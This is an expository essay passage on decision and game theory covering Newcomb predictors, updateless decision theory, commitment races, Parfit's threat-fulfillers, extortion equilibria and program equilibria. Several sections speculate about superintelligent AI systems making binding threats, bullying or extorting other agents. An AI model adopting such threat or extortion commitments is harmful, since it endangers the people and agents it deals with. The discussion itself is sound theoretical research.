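*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* makes the problem precise by having both sides search for mathematical proofs. The agent looks for a proof that one of its actions leads to $1,001,000, then for $1,000,000, then for $1,000, and then for nothing, and takes the first action for which it finds one. The predictor searches for a proof of what the agent will do. One side uses Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for whole numbers, and the other uses ZFC, a much stronger set that can prove that whatever Peano arithmetic proves is true.

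Suppose the agent has the stronger axioms but can search only proofs up to a certain length, while the predictor has the weaker axioms and no limit. The agent can then prove that the predictor will expect it to take one box if and only if it does, and therefore that taking one box leads to $1,000,000. It can't prove that any action leads to more, so it takes one box and gets the money.

Suppose the two sides swap axioms and limits. The agent can search long enough to reproduce everything the predictor does. If the predictor filled the box, the agent can prove that taking both boxes leads to $1,001,000, so it takes both. If the predictor left the box empty, the agent can prove that taking both leads to $1,000 and finds no proof of anything better, so it again takes both. The predictor's stronger axioms let it prove in advance that the agent will take both boxes either way, so it leaves the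 box empty.

Greater computing power hurts the agent here because, with its weaker axioms, it cannot prove that the predictor's reasoning is reliable. A comment below the post notes that such an agent may be right to take both boxes. The agent in the first version does well because it can prove that the predictor will predict its choice correctly.

The same difficulty can arise when two agents divide money. In *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma*, each player writes down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote, and otherwise they get nothing. A woman playing against an updateless agent doesn't quite know how such agents work, but she remembers hearing that they predict very well. She writes 9, confident that the agent will foresee this and write 1. It does, so she gets $9 even though she couldn't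 possibly simulate the agent.

Decision theorists disagree about whether this counts against updateless decision theory. A contributor to *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a fair problem* argued that it doesn't, because no theory can do well on every problem in which the payoff depends on more than an agent's choice or predictions of that choice. The contributor called being harmed by one's own predictive power "just life when interacting with other agents". In some games, other players have a reason to eliminate anyone who becomes too rational.

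Wei Dai thought a theory could handle Drescher's problem well without doing worse on others. He also saw little use in excluding unfair problems. In his view, theorists should look for the theory that does best on the mix of problems that agents, including AI systems, will face.

### Settling a policy before the calculation is finished

Wei Dai had sketched a successor to his theory, called UDT2. He thought it did better on Drescher's problem than the version that chooses among policies, though it was less elegant than he had hoped. One way to get this improvement is for the agent to choose its policy before it has calculated much. After a second of thought, it hasn't yet simulated the predictor, so it still regards the prediction as depending on its policy. It commits to taking one box, whatever it works out later, and gets the million dollars.

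In Chicken, the same remedy brings back the commitment race. Suppose two programs have each other's source code. One takes a second to decide to go straight, while the other thinks for an hour, predicts this and swerves. This is the earlier game of committing or waiting, except that the programs wait by thinking instead of watching the road. If both decide after a second, they may crash because neither has had time to work out that the other was reasoning the same way.

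Computer scientists had already treated deciding how much to think as a move in a game. *Deliberation in Equilibrium* (Larson and Sandholm, 2000) models two bargainers who each have a problem too hard to solve exactly and may gain by pooling their problems. Until a deadline, each can spend computing time on its own problem, the other's or the joint one, and how it spends that time is part of its strategy.

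Some decision theorists use logical inductors to study agents that are still partway through their calculations. A logical inductor is an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before it can prove or disprove them, and improves these probabilities the longer it runs. By definition, nobody using an efficient betting strategy can make unlimited profits against it while risking only a limited amount. For example, it might at first assign a probability of 50% to the trillionth digit of pi being odd. Once it has had time to compute the digit, that probability will be close to 0 or 1. Whether a given program goes straight in Chicken is also a mathematical question, so a logical inductor can estimate the probability that it does.

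An updateless agent with a logical inductor must decide how long to run it before using its probabilities to choose a policy. Suppose a predictor runs the counterfactual mugging with the trillionth digit of pi instead of a coin. If the digit is even, it asks for $100. If the digit is odd, it gives $10,000 to an agent that would have paid. Paying is the better policy if the probability of an odd digit is above 1 in 101.

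If the agent first computes the digit and finds it is even, it assigns a probability of about zero to an odd digit and refuses to pay. It does better on average if it chooses its policy before doing the calculation. But if it used its earliest probabilities for every decision, it would keep acting on guesses that more thought would correct.

### Soto's argument and the replies

Martín Soto, who had researched updateless agents with logical inductors, argued in 2024 that there is no perfect point at which to stop. He was responding to people who expected superintelligent AI systems to avoid bargaining failures simply by being updateless.

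Soto's argument is about what an agent lets its actions depend on. As in Kokotajlo's argument, a driver who yields when the other driver has committed avoids crashes but gives the other driver a reason to commit. Thinking about the other driver can have the same effect as looking at him, because even a vague thought about his incentives is a rough simulation of him.

Soto argues that an agent can't avoid the problem by learning everything and then deciding which information to use, because the same problem arises in that decision. If the decision depends on everything the agent has learned, others can still take advantage of the agent. Otherwise, the agent has fixed part of its policy in ignorance. Soto thinks functional decision theory has the same problem, because it starts from a given set of beliefs about which choices depend on which. If those beliefs favour committing without further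 thought, so does the theory.

Yudkowsky replied that updatelessness isn't a refusal to learn. In his view, an updateless agent responds to new information as its past self would have wanted, so information can't harm it. It would need to stay ignorant only if a perverse agent punished it for knowing something, and that agent would lose by doing so.

Soto agreed that an updateless agent can learn, and admitted that he had caricatured such agents in places. But the agent still has to decide in advance how its actions will depend on what it learns. It might resolve to compute the trillionth digit of pi if a quiz host asks for it, but to ignore the digit if a predictor asks for $100. This works well if the agent has thought of both situations and judged them correctly. Soto worries that real agents have to choose their policies long before they know enough, and that agents with different early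 beliefs will choose policies that clash. He has seen no convincing argument that the beliefs of superintelligent systems will be similar enough to prevent such clashes. According to Soto, Yudkowsky thinks it very likely that these systems will avoid them.

Another commenter proposed designing agents that no information can harm. Such a driver would still go straight often enough, after learning that the other driver had committed to going straight, to make the other regret committing. Soto asked why the driver would want to go straight once he knew the other wouldn't swerve. Soto added that the committed driver could also adopt a policy of punishing anyone whose idea of fairness was too far from his own.

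Soto leaves open whether superintelligent systems will end up in destructive races. They might find that some kinds of information are nearly always safe to learn, and he mentions promising unpublished work on settings where little information is harmful. He is unsure which agents would survive in the long run. Those that stake everything on their early beliefs may be ruined, like gamblers who bet their whole fortune on a favourable game, while those that always adapt may lose their resources to bullies. On balance, he thinks most superintelligent systems are unlikely to settle on the same degree of updatelessness or to coordinate easily.

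One compromise is to have a small, quick program choose policies for a larger, more thorough one to carry out. The small program keeps learning, but much more slowly than the large one. If it recommends paying in a counterfactual mugging, the large program will pay for a long time, even after it has worked out that paying only loses money. The small program may eventually change its recommendation, so the large program's commitments last without being permanent. Someone still has to choose how quickly the small program learns.

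### When a new possibility comes to mind

An agent that settles its policy early may not have thought of some possibilities. Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023), in *Open-minded updatelessness*, argue that commitment races could push early AI systems into this position.

Macé and colleagues propose that an agent should reconsider its policy when it becomes aware of a new possibility. It revises its prior, meaning the probabilities it had before making any observations, to what it should have been had the agent known of the possibility from the start. It then follows the policy that looks best under the revised prior, rather than simply updating its beliefs on everything it has seen.

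In one of their cases, Alice makes a commitment and later realises that the predictor might be "Crazy". The original coin-toss version of counterfactual mugging can illustrate this, with some details added here. Alice has resolved to pay the $100 on heads, and the coin lands heads. She realises only after the toss that the predictor might be a crazy one that gives the $10,000 on tails to people who would have refused to pay on heads.

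| Probability Alice should have given to a crazy predictor | Average value of a policy of paying | Average value of a policy of refusing |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $4,950 | $0 |
| 10% | $4,450 | $500 |
| 49.5% | $2,475 | $2,475 |
| 60% | $1,950 | $3,000 |

If 10 percent would have been a reasonable estimate, Alice still pays, even though she knows the coin has landed heads and she will get nothing in return. If 60 percent would have been reasonable, she refuses. An agent that updated on the coin in the ordinary way would refuse in both cases, and one that stuck to its original prior would pay in both. A reply to a critic in the discussion below *Open-minded updatelessness* defends using the prior Alice should have had instead of the one she had when she was less aware.

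In Chicken, a driver might resolve to go straight without considering that the other driver could do the same. When he does consider it, he asks what probability he should have given it. If that probability is above the earlier threshold of 1 in 34, he goes back to waiting, unless he has already thrown out his steering wheel.

A commenter on the proposal thought an agent that only updated its beliefs would lose some of the benefits of being updateless and become easy to exploit. He wanted to see whether revising the prior would avoid this. Updating beliefs and revising the prior may be hard to tell apart in practice. A driver may never have imagined an opponent who goes straight no matter what. When he meets one, he learns a fact and also becomes aware of a new possibility. If this leads him to swerve, bullies gain from his open-mindedness. Soto thinks the proposal helps identify which partial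 commitments are worth making but doesn't remove the trade-off between commitment and knowledge. Others in the debate hope it can do more.

*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski, 2024) describes a predictor that repeats a counterfactual mugging using the same coin toss each time. With the payoffs used above, agreeing to pay each $100 request had an expected value of $4,950 before the toss, so a fully updateless agent keeps paying. After 100 requests, it has lost $10,000, even though it knew throughout that the coin had landed heads.

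Becoming aware that the requests might continue doesn't by itself give the agent a reason to stop. If the predictor would also have given it $10,000 per request on tails, paying each time is still the better policy under the revised prior. Open-mindedness helps only if the agent should have had different beliefs about such a predictor from the start. For example, the agent might decide that a predictor who keeps asking for money would probably never have paid out on tails.

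## What if the threatener ignores the victim's policy?

A victim who always refuses is safe from a blackmailer who first checks whether she would pay. But if she can commit to refusing, he can commit to threatening her whatever policy he expects her to follow, and to carrying out the threat if she refuses. When such an unconditional threatener meets a victim who always refuses, he gets −1 and she gets −5, the worst result for each of them in the blackmail game.

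For any argument that a victim should refuse regardless of the harm to her, the blackmailer seems to have an equally good argument for threatening her regardless of the harm to him. Philosophers noticed this symmetry well before anyone proposed timeless decision theory.

### Parfit's desert island

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines a world where nobody can deceive anyone else, perhaps because lie detectors have become cheap and accurate, and where people never do anything they believe will be worse for themselves. Someone there would benefit from becoming what Parfit calls a threat-fulfiller, a person who always carries out his threats even when doing so is worse for him. Everyone would believe him, so he could demand the largest share of anything that needed his cooperation. The worst threat-fulfillers could enslave other people by threatening to destroy everyone, themselves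 included.

Parfit's answer is to become a threat-ignorer, someone who never gives in to a threat, even when refusing is worse for him. A threat-fulfiller who can see this has no reason to threaten him, because the threat would fail and the threat-fulfiller would then carry it out, leaving himself worse off.

Parfit imagines two people on a desert island. One makes the other his slave by threatening to blow up the island with a bomb. Killing the master wouldn't help, because the bomb goes off unless he regularly dials a secret number. The slave then visibly turns himself into a threat-ignorer, which ends his slavery. Parfit remarks in passing that the master had "foolishly" not threatened to ignore such a change.

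The slave's escape depends on this oversight. The master could have announced at the start that he would blow up the island if the slave ever became a threat-ignorer. The slave would have believed him, since the master carries out all his threats, and would have had good reason not to change. If the slave had become a threat-ignorer before the master acquired the bomb, the master would have had no use for it. Parfit's solution therefore works only for a victim who changes before the threatener thinks to forbid the change.

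In an appendix, Parfit notes that a threat-ignorer can be regarded as a special kind of threat-fulfiller, one who has threatened to ignore other people's threats. But he adds that a threat-fulfiller can end up better off than if nobody had changed, while someone who merely ignores threats can only avoid a loss.

Parfit thinks each person would probably do better by acquiring both dispositions, so long as the others don't copy him. If everyone acquired them, nobody would gain from threats any more, and everyone would run the risk of someone foolishly threatening a person who ignores threats, so they might all be worse off than before. Parfit adds that nobody would gain from the change if making it caused everyone else to make it too, but he considers this unlikely in a large society. A timeless agent would take the possibility more seriously, because it would count everyone who reasons as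 it does, whether or not it influences them.

In Parfit's island story, the master forgets that the slave has become a threat-ignorer and threatens to blow them both up unless the slave hands over a coconut. The slave refuses, and both die. Parfit concludes that it was rational for the slave to become a threat-ignorer but irrational to keep the coconut. Schwarz makes the same judgment about the woman who won't pay a dollar to avoid ruin.

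### Gauthier on carrying out a failed threat

The blackmailer's commitment raises the same question about rationality. In *Devil's Bargains* (1984), the philosopher David Lewis describes the puzzle in nuclear deterrence. It may be right to intend to retaliate, since the intention could prevent an attack, but wrong to retaliate after an attack, since that would only do further useless harm. The philosopher David Gauthier held at the time that retaliating would be right as well.

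In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier (1994) withdrew this defence of deterrence. He proposed that an agent should keep a commitment if keeping it leaves him better off than if he had never made one. Suppose a farmer promises to help his neighbour harvest next week if the neighbour helps him this week. Once he has been helped, he would gain by breaking his word, especially if he is about to retire to Florida. But he is still better off helping in return than if he had promised nothing and harvested alone, so on Gauthier's proposal he should keep his promise.

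Threats normally fail this test. Suppose the same farmer threatens to stop maintaining a shared lane unless his neighbour does half the work, and the neighbour still does none. If the farmer carries out his threat, neither has a usable lane. Without the threat, he would have maintained the lane alone, which he prefers to having none. Carrying out the threat is therefore irrational by Gauthier's test, and a rational farmer who knows this can't sincerely make it. The same is true of a single threat in the blackmail game, where the blackmailer gets −1 if he carries it out and would have got 0 if he had never made it.

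The test also rules out some promises that would be worth making. Suppose harvesting alone is worth 5 to the farmer, while exchanging help with his neighbour has an 80 percent chance of being worth 8 and a 20 percent chance of being worth nothing. Promising to return the neighbour's help is then worth 6.4 on average. But if the exchange turns out to be worth nothing, under the test he should break his promise, and in Gauthier's example a neighbour who foresees this won't help.

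Gauthier addresses this by applying the test to policies. A firm might have a policy of retaliating whenever a competitor cuts prices. Retaliating in a particular case may lose the firm money, but Gauthier considers it rational if the firm is still better off than it would have been without the policy.

Suppose the professional extortionist has threatened ten victims, of whom four paid and six refused. He has gained 8 and will lose 6 by carrying out the six threats, so he will still be 2 ahead of where he would be without his policy. Gauthier was setting morality and law aside, and under his test, prudence alone requires the extortionist to punish all six.

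In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, Parfit (2001) objects that a commitment's past benefits are a poor reason to keep it. Suppose ignoring threats once saved the slave's life, and a rescue party has just landed on the beach. If past benefits were enough, he should still refuse to hand over the coconut, even though he would be blown up minutes before being freed. Parfit thinks the idea of standing by a commitment has some appeal for promises but makes little sense for threats.

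If Parfit is right, it is irrational for an unconditional threatener to punish a victim who has already refused. But his irrationality doesn't protect her, because she still loses 5 if he punishes her. She needs to know how likely she is to meet such a threatener and whether her own policy affects that likelihood.

### Why timeless decision theory leaves the case open

Yudkowsky had already acknowledged this gap in *Timeless Decision Theory*, his 2009 post on problems he couldn't solve. He wrote that his theory works only when the other agent's decision depends solely on the timeless agent's own choice, as with the driver in the desert and Newcomb's predictor, or when the situation is symmetric, as in a Prisoner's Dilemma between two timeless agents.

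The theory gives no general answer when the other agent's decision depends on how one's own decision depends on it. Even in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a timeless agent wants to cooperate only with an opponent who will cooperate if and only if it does. The opponent wants the same, so whether either cooperates depends on what the other's cooperation depends on, which Yudkowsky called an "infinite regress of conditionality". Two agents in identical positions can end this regress, but a blackmailer and his victim have different options and payoffs.

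The regress in the blackmail game goes like this:

1. The blackmailer threatens only people who would pay, so the victim's best policy is to refuse.

2. He commits to threatening everyone. Refusing now costs her 5 and paying costs 2, so she considers a more refined policy. She will refuse blackmailers who respond to her policy and pay those who don't.

3. He predicts this and stops responding to her policy, because that is how he gets paid.

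4. She predicts that too. She decides to pay only a blackmailer who would have ignored her policy even if he had expected her to refuse.

5. He now has a reason to become that kind of blackmailer.

If the two were programs that each ran the other before deciding, neither would ever finish. Treating one side's policy as fixed would end the regress. But as with the baron and the countess, the result then depends on whose policy is fixed, and the theory doesn't determine that.

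One LessWrong contributor tried to show that timeless agents can't always refuse to be blackmailed by each other. In his example, one agent owns a cookie and the other can send a letter threatening to destroy the universe unless he gets it. If the owner is committed to never handing over the cookie, sending the letter would ruin them both, just as keeping the cookie would ruin them both if the blackmailer is committed to his threat. So if timeless reasoning led the owner to refuse whatever the blackmailer does, it would also lead the blackmailer to send the letter whatever the owner's policy is, and the universe would be destroyed. He concluded that the theory can't recommend refusing unconditionally.

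One respondent pointed out that this argument requires the two positions to be exactly alike, because a timeless agent can treat another's choice as its own only if both are running the same calculation on the same problem. The respondent agreed that nobody had shown that timeless agents avoid such conflicts, but thought this was because the theory is undefined in these cases.

### How many unconditional threateners make paying worthwhile?

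A victim who doesn't know which kind of blackmailer she will meet can still compare policies. Let *f* be the share of possible threateners who are unconditional. The rest threaten only people who would pay, and we assume for now that they predict this perfectly. A victim who pays is threatened in every encounter and loses 2 each time. A victim who refuses is threatened only by the unconditional ones and loses 5 each time, or 5*f* per encounter on average. Refusing is therefore better when 5*f* is less than 2, or *f* is below 0.4.

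| Share of threateners who are unconditional | Average payoff from paying | Average payoff from refusing |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −2 | 0 |
| 10% | −2 | −0.5 |
| 40% | −2 | −2 |
| 60% | −2 | −3 |
| 100% | −2 | −5 |

A victim who plans to refuse and gets a threat anyway can infer that this threatener is unconditional, because nobody else would have threatened her. Paying him would save her 3. But if she pays whenever she makes this inference, her policy is to pay, and the other blackmailers would have predicted that and threatened her too. As long as *f* is below 0.4, an updateless victim still refuses and takes the loss.

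The 40 percent threshold falls if the other blackmailers sometimes threaten a refuser or overlook someone who would pay. If they are right 90 percent of the time, refusing is the better policy only when *f* is below about 30 percent.

Refusing is better if *f* is below *d*/*h*, the loss from paying divided by the threatened harm, so a smaller demand again makes refusing harder to justify. If the demand falls from 2 to 0.5, the threshold falls from 40 percent to 10 percent. In Schwarz's example, where a dollar buys off ruin, the threshold would be about one in a million if ruin is as bad as losing a million dollars. So when a threat is catastrophic and the demand is small, a few unconditional threateners are enough to make paying the better policy, and conditional blackmailers can then collect from the victim as well.

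A victim who could tell the two kinds of threatener apart before answering would do better still. She could pay the unconditional threateners and refuse the others, losing 2*f* on average. If *f* is 10 percent, she loses 0.2, compared with 0.5 for refusing everyone and 2 for paying everyone. But this policy would give the other blackmailers a reason to become unconditional, since each would then get 2 from her instead of 0. If they all did, *f* would rise to 100 percent and she would lose 2 every time.

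### What keeps the share low?

The usual answer is that threatening people who refuse is a waste. Suppose a blackmailer gains 2 from each victim who pays and loses 1 on each victim he threatens who refuses. An unconditional threatener threatens everyone, while a perfect predictor threatens only those who will pay. If half of all victims refuse, the unconditional threatener averages 0.5 per victim and the predictor averages 1. If all of them refuse, the unconditional threatener averages −1 and the predictor averages 0. Whatever the share of refusers, a blackmailer who can predict them does at least as well by leaving them alone.

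This answer works if victims' policies are fixed, but unconditional threats might benefit threateners by changing those policies. Suppose 35 percent of threateners are unconditional and every victim refuses. If enough others joined them to bring the share above 40 percent, victims would do better to pay, and every threatener would gain 2 per encounter. Each threatener would like this to happen, but one who joins alone loses 1 per encounter without changing the victims' policies. Threateners therefore have a free-rider problem, which helps their victims.

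A single blackmailer who deals with many victims doesn't face this problem. Suppose a hundred people are watching him and the first ten refuse. He loses 10 by punishing them, but gains 180 if the other ninety conclude that he is serious and pay. They might instead have decided to ignore his record, since paying only blackmailers with a history of punishing refusals gives every blackmailer a reason to build such a history. But they would lose heavily under that policy against somebody who punishes refusals whatever their policy is.

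Poor information can also lead a threatener to ignore an individual victim's policy. A blackmailer who can't distinguish people who would pay from people who would refuse has to threaten all of them or none. Threatening them all is worthwhile if more than a third would pay. One victim's decision to refuse doesn't influence him. However, if many victims reason as she does, their decisions together determine whether blackmail is profitable, and a timeless victim would take this into account.

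None of these calculations covers someone who enjoys doing harm, or an agent that committed itself before considering whether its victims would refuse. Such agents may make threats even when doing so leaves them worse off. How many of them survive depends on how threateners fare across the whole population in the long run.

### Nuking rocks

Yudkowsky has defended refusal with an argument about "rocks", meaning agents that do the same thing whatever anyone else does. He uses the Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma, in which either player can also choose to "nuke", which gives both players −100. An older LessWrong post, *Blackmail, Nukes and the Prisoner's Dilemma*, gave this option to the baron and the countess. The baron defects if the countess cooperates and nukes them both otherwise. She takes his rule as fixed, so she cooperates and he gets the best payoff in the game.

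Under the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs given earlier, the countess gets 0 and the baron gets 6. A rock that always defected would have got 1, because the baron would have had no reason to threaten something that couldn't respond. Yudkowsky, quoted in *Game theory of "Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma"* (2025), argues that a rational agent should always do at least as well as a rock, since it could behave like one. It should be able to respond to offers, which can take both players from 1 to 5, but it gains nothing from being able to respond to threats. He makes an exception for opponents who will accept a loss to punish particular ways of making decisions.

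The post's author replies in the role of a bully who nukes rocks so that nobody can escape him by turning into a rock, and so that his other victims stay convinced they should surrender. He accepts losing the occasional rock as a result. Against him, a rock that always defects gets −100 and a victim who surrenders gets 0, so the comparison with rocks now favours surrender. The bully describes himself as a rock that always plays Hawk, the equivalent of going straight in Chicken, and asks whether his opponents will really do the same.

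However, nuking a rock instead of defecting against it lowers the bully's payoff by 101. If his other victims would otherwise have defected, each one who surrenders brings him 6 instead of 1, so he needs at least 21 surrenders to make up for one rock. If they would otherwise have cooperated, he gains only 1 from each surrender and needs more than 101. The tactic can therefore benefit him only if refusers are rare, and it becomes ruinous as more agents adopt Yudkowsky's advice. But a bully who has truly bound himself will still nuke refusers after the tactic stops benefiting him.

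Defenders of timeless reasoning also reply that a real rock with "Hawk" painted on it has no interests and gains nothing from winning. If somebody with interests of his own put it there, the game began when he decided to do so, probably because he expected others to yield. If they had been known never to yield, he would have had no reason to put it there. This reply works against a bully who thought about his victims before committing himself, but not against one who avoided thinking about them so that their policies couldn't influence him. Kokotajlo expects commitment races to encourage this avoidance.

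### The debate under Kokotajlo's post

In the comments on *The Commitment Races problem*, Yudkowsky wrote that such races occur only between agents who will "act like idiots" when they meet an opponent who seems to be committed. If somebody demanded six of the ten dollars in the ultimatum game, he would accept just rarely enough that the demand earned no more on average than the five dollars from a fair split, so committing earlier wouldn't help the other player. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, he had refused to believe that two perfectly rational agents who understood each other must both defect, and had looked for an alternative. He suggested being equally suspicious of the idea that whoever moves logically first gets nine dollars.

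Kokotajlo accepted that truly rational agents would probably handle such cases well, but he worried about the AI systems that people will actually build. If asked for a theory of rationality today, experts would offer causal decision theory, evidential decision theory or the best responses of standard game theory, and developers might deliberately design a system to follow one of these. A system might also learn similar habits from its surroundings while it was still unsophisticated, since choosing by consequences works well when few other agents are involved. By the time it could improve itself, it might already have been drawn into the precommitment race.

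Wei Dai thought this exchange made the problem sound closer to solved than it is. He wasn't sure a good solution exists even in theory. He had worked on it occasionally since 2009 without much progress, and others seemed to have got stuck in about the same place. Yudkowsky had explained what he would do in one game, but Wei Dai didn't know how to turn that into a general decision theory, even an informal one. He found it just as plausible that clever agents would keep trying to win the races, perhaps with some trade and cooperation. Yudkowsky agreed that he didn't know how to resolve a basic structural problem, and said he had only been describing properties a solution would need.

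Kokotajlo suggested that the answer might be more complicated than a simple decision theory. An agent could choose by expected consequences but have a built-in rule against being exploited, so that it would reject any action it judged to be giving in to exploitation. An opponent might find a form of exploitation the agent didn't recognise, and an oversensitive rule could make the agent turn down good deals, but Kokotajlo thought these difficulties might be manageable.

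Another participant doubted that such a rule could reliably protect an agent, because it deters exploiters only if they respond to it. An exploiter can reason as the victim does and conclude that it will lose bargaining power if it compromises to avoid conflict. It may then adopt its own strict rule against accepting fair terms. It may also refuse to revise its view of its opponents, for fear that learning about them would weaken its position. When such an exploiter meets an agent with a rule against being exploited, both agents suffer.

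Kokotajlo answered that an agent that never gives in can't be exploited, because exploitation means that the exploiter benefits. Such an agent can still suffer terrible harm from opponents who gain nothing by inflicting it. The other participant agreed, but said this made it almost trivially true that refusing prevents exploitation, and that the hard part is refusing without losing too much. He also rejected the idea that a threatener that carries out a useless threat must be stupid, since it may have made a commitment that looked profitable beforehand but turned out badly.

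Both thought that some differences between the sides favour fairness. The participant who raised the objection expected few agents to commit to harming anyone who refuses, because an agent would need fairly extreme values and little to lose before it wanted to. Kokotajlo pointed out that bullying looks attractive to an agent that expects every opponent to give in, but wasteful or dangerous to one that expects many to resist. He expected bullies to meet resistance, because people and AI systems will probably start out with some learned defences against exploitation. But neither was confident that these differences are large enough to remove the problem.

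They also disagreed about how reassuring the example of human society is. Wei Dai thought people handle threats badly, since governments often negotiate with terrorists and many people give in to threats of hell that he considers empty. He thought AI systems that learn from people might do no better. Kokotajlo replied that most people would pay a ransom for someone they love, yet kidnapping is rare in most countries because governments suppress it. He expected AI systems to build similar institutions, which would limit the number of threateners by force whether or not their victims had learned to refuse.

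DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, takes a similar view to the participant who thought exploiters could be equally stubborn. He expects intelligent agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict, but he finds the usual arguments for this overconfident. He also warns against assuming that agents who follow theories like Yudkowsky's will come to dominate, because they won't necessarily acquire more resources than others, even if their theory gives the highest expected payoff by its own way of calculating.

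## What would an equilibrium without extortion look like?

Suppose every potential victim refuses threats but accepts good offers, and every potential threatener knows this. A threat can then only leave the threatener worse off, so nobody makes one, and the victims never suffer for refusing. Ordinary trade carries on as before.

Yudkowsky stated the rule behind this proposal in August 2009, while arguing with Wei Dai about who moves logically first. In his view, an agent shouldn't respond to most threats, because responding gives others a reason to threaten it. It should respond to offers it wants others to have a reason to make. If an opponent binds himself to destroy the universe unless he gets a ransom, the agent refuses and dies with him, even if he had bound himself to ignore its decision. If an opponent offers silver for gold at a rate that benefits both, the agent trades.

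This arrangement can last only if nobody gains by abandoning it and the agents can tell threats from offers.

### Two equilibria in the blackmail game

Suppose a blackmailer must carry out any threat they make, and each side chooses a policy before the game starts. The blackmailer's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Victim pays if threatened | Victim refuses if threatened |
|---|---|---|
| Blackmailer threatens | 2, −2 | −1, −5 |
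| Blackmailer doesn't threaten | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

"Don't threaten, refuse" is a Nash equilibrium, as is the "threaten, pay" outcome described earlier. The blackmailer would lose 1 by threatening a victim who refuses, and the victim can't improve on 0 by switching strategies.

The second equilibrium, the one without extortion, is the weaker of the two. It isn't subgame perfect, because a victim who has received a binding threat does better to pay. Refusing is also "weakly dominated", meaning that paying is better if a threat arrives and just as good if none does. A victim certain that nobody will threaten her has no reason to prefer either policy, but if she thinks there is even a slight chance of a threat, and her policy doesn't affect that chance, she should plan to pay.

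She has a definite reason to refuse only if some threateners can see or predict her policy. If they do so perfectly, refusing is better as long as less than 40 percent of all threateners are unconditional, as before.

This limit depends only on the ratio of the two kinds of blackmailer, so both can be rare. Suppose that in each encounter she has a 3 percent chance of meeting a blackmailer who threatens only people who would pay, and a 1 percent chance of meeting an unconditional one. On average she then loses 0.08 per encounter if her policy is to pay and 0.05 if it is to refuse, so refusing is slightly better.

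### How refusers turn into payers

In a large population of victims whose policies nobody can see, a threat against a random victim gains 2 − 3*q* on average, where *q* is the share who refuse. Threats stop being worthwhile once more than two thirds refuse, but extortion can still return.

1. At first, 80 percent of victims refuse. A threat loses 0.4 on average, so nobody makes one.

2. Without threats, people who would pay do exactly as well as people who would refuse. Newcomers who never learned to refuse suffer no harm from it, and others forget. The share who refuse can drift down to 60 percent without anyone noticing.

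3. A threat now gains 0.2 on average, so blackmailers start making them.

4. Each victim who refuses a threat loses 5, while each one who pays loses 2. Victims learn to pay, which makes threats more profitable still. Once everyone pays, each threat gains 2.

The population can't drift back the same way. When everyone else pays, a person who refuses loses 3 more each time she is threatened, and she deters nobody because blackmailers can't tell her apart from those who pay. For the population to return, more than two thirds of victims would have to start refusing at about the same time. Occasional threats made by mistake also push the population towards extortion, since they hurt refusers more than payers.

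A few blackmailers who can read their victims' policies would have the opposite effect, because they take money only from people who would pay. If there are enough of them relative to the unconditional threateners, paying is a costly habit and refusers remain common. An arrangement without extortion may therefore be more stable if somebody occasionally tests it. Victims who refuse out of pride, like those Schwarz described, would also help keep it stable.

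### Programs that read each other's code

Victims benefit when blackmailers can see their policies. However, agents that can read each other's source code won't necessarily settle on the equilibrium without extortion, because this transparency also makes many other outcomes stable.

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) studies games in which each player submits a program that can read the other players' programs before choosing a move. A program equilibrium is a set of programs such that no player can gain by submitting a different one. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players can submit a program that cooperates if the two programs' texts are identical and defects otherwise. With the payoffs used earlier, each player then gets 5. A player who submits anything else faces a program that defects, and gets at most 1.

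Tennenholtz extended this to every game with a finite number of moves. He begins with each player's "threat point", the most that player can get when all the others try to minimize that player's payoff. He then considers any combination of strategies, including randomized ones, that gives every player at least that much. Each player submits a program that plays its part if all the programs' texts match, and punishes the deviator if one doesn't. Nobody gains by deviating, so the combination is a program equilibrium.

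In the blackmail game, the victim's threat point is −2, because her best response to someone who always threatens is to pay. The blackmailer's is 0, because he can hold back if she always refuses. The theorem therefore covers all of these outcomes:

| What the programs do | Blackmailer | Victim |
|---|---|---|
| Blackmailer never threatens | 0 | 0 |
| Blackmailer threatens half the time, and victim pays | 1 | −1 |
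| Blackmailer always threatens, and victim pays | 2 | −2 |
| Blackmailer threatens half the time, and victim refuses two thirds of the threats | 0 | −2 |

The programs can support any average payment from 0 to 2 by varying how often the blackmailer threatens. They can even support the outcome in the last row, where a third of encounters end with the blackmailer carrying out his threat and neither side gains anything.

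In the second row, for example, the blackmailer's program threatens half the time if the victim's program is the expected one, and every time otherwise. The victim's program pays if the blackmailer's program is the expected one, and refuses otherwise. If the victim instead submits a program that always refuses, the blackmailer's program threatens her every time, so she gets −5 instead of −1. If the blackmailer instead submits a program that always threatens, the victim's program refuses, so he gets −1 instead of 1.

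A victim with visible code does well against a blackmailer who leaves refusers alone. But the blackmailer can also submit a program that punishes refusers, and the victim has to choose her program before she sees his. The players' disagreement about who should yield becomes a disagreement about which programs to submit.

*A Commitment Folk Theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) proves a similar result for conditional commitments in general between two players, and calls their potential "essentially unlimited". Folk theorems for repeated games reach much the same conclusion, but in those games the players need future rounds to punish each other. With conditional commitments, a single round is enough because each player's commitment already includes the punishment.

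Fortnow (2008), in *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time*, notes that Tennenholtz's theorem covers players who randomize separately, while that of Kalai and colleagues also covers players who coordinate their random choices. In Chicken, if both drivers randomize separately and go straight with the same probability, each has an expected payoff of at most about 0.04, whereas a shared coin gives each an expected payoff of 2. Kalai and colleagues create such a coin with "jointly controlled lotteries". For instance, each driver secretly picks heads or tails, and the first goes straight if the picks match, the second if they differ. As long as one driver picks at random, the other can't bias the result.

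Like the Freaky Fairness program, programs that look for exact copies of themselves reject any opponent whose text differs at all. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) calls an equilibrium between such programs "highly fragile" for this reason.

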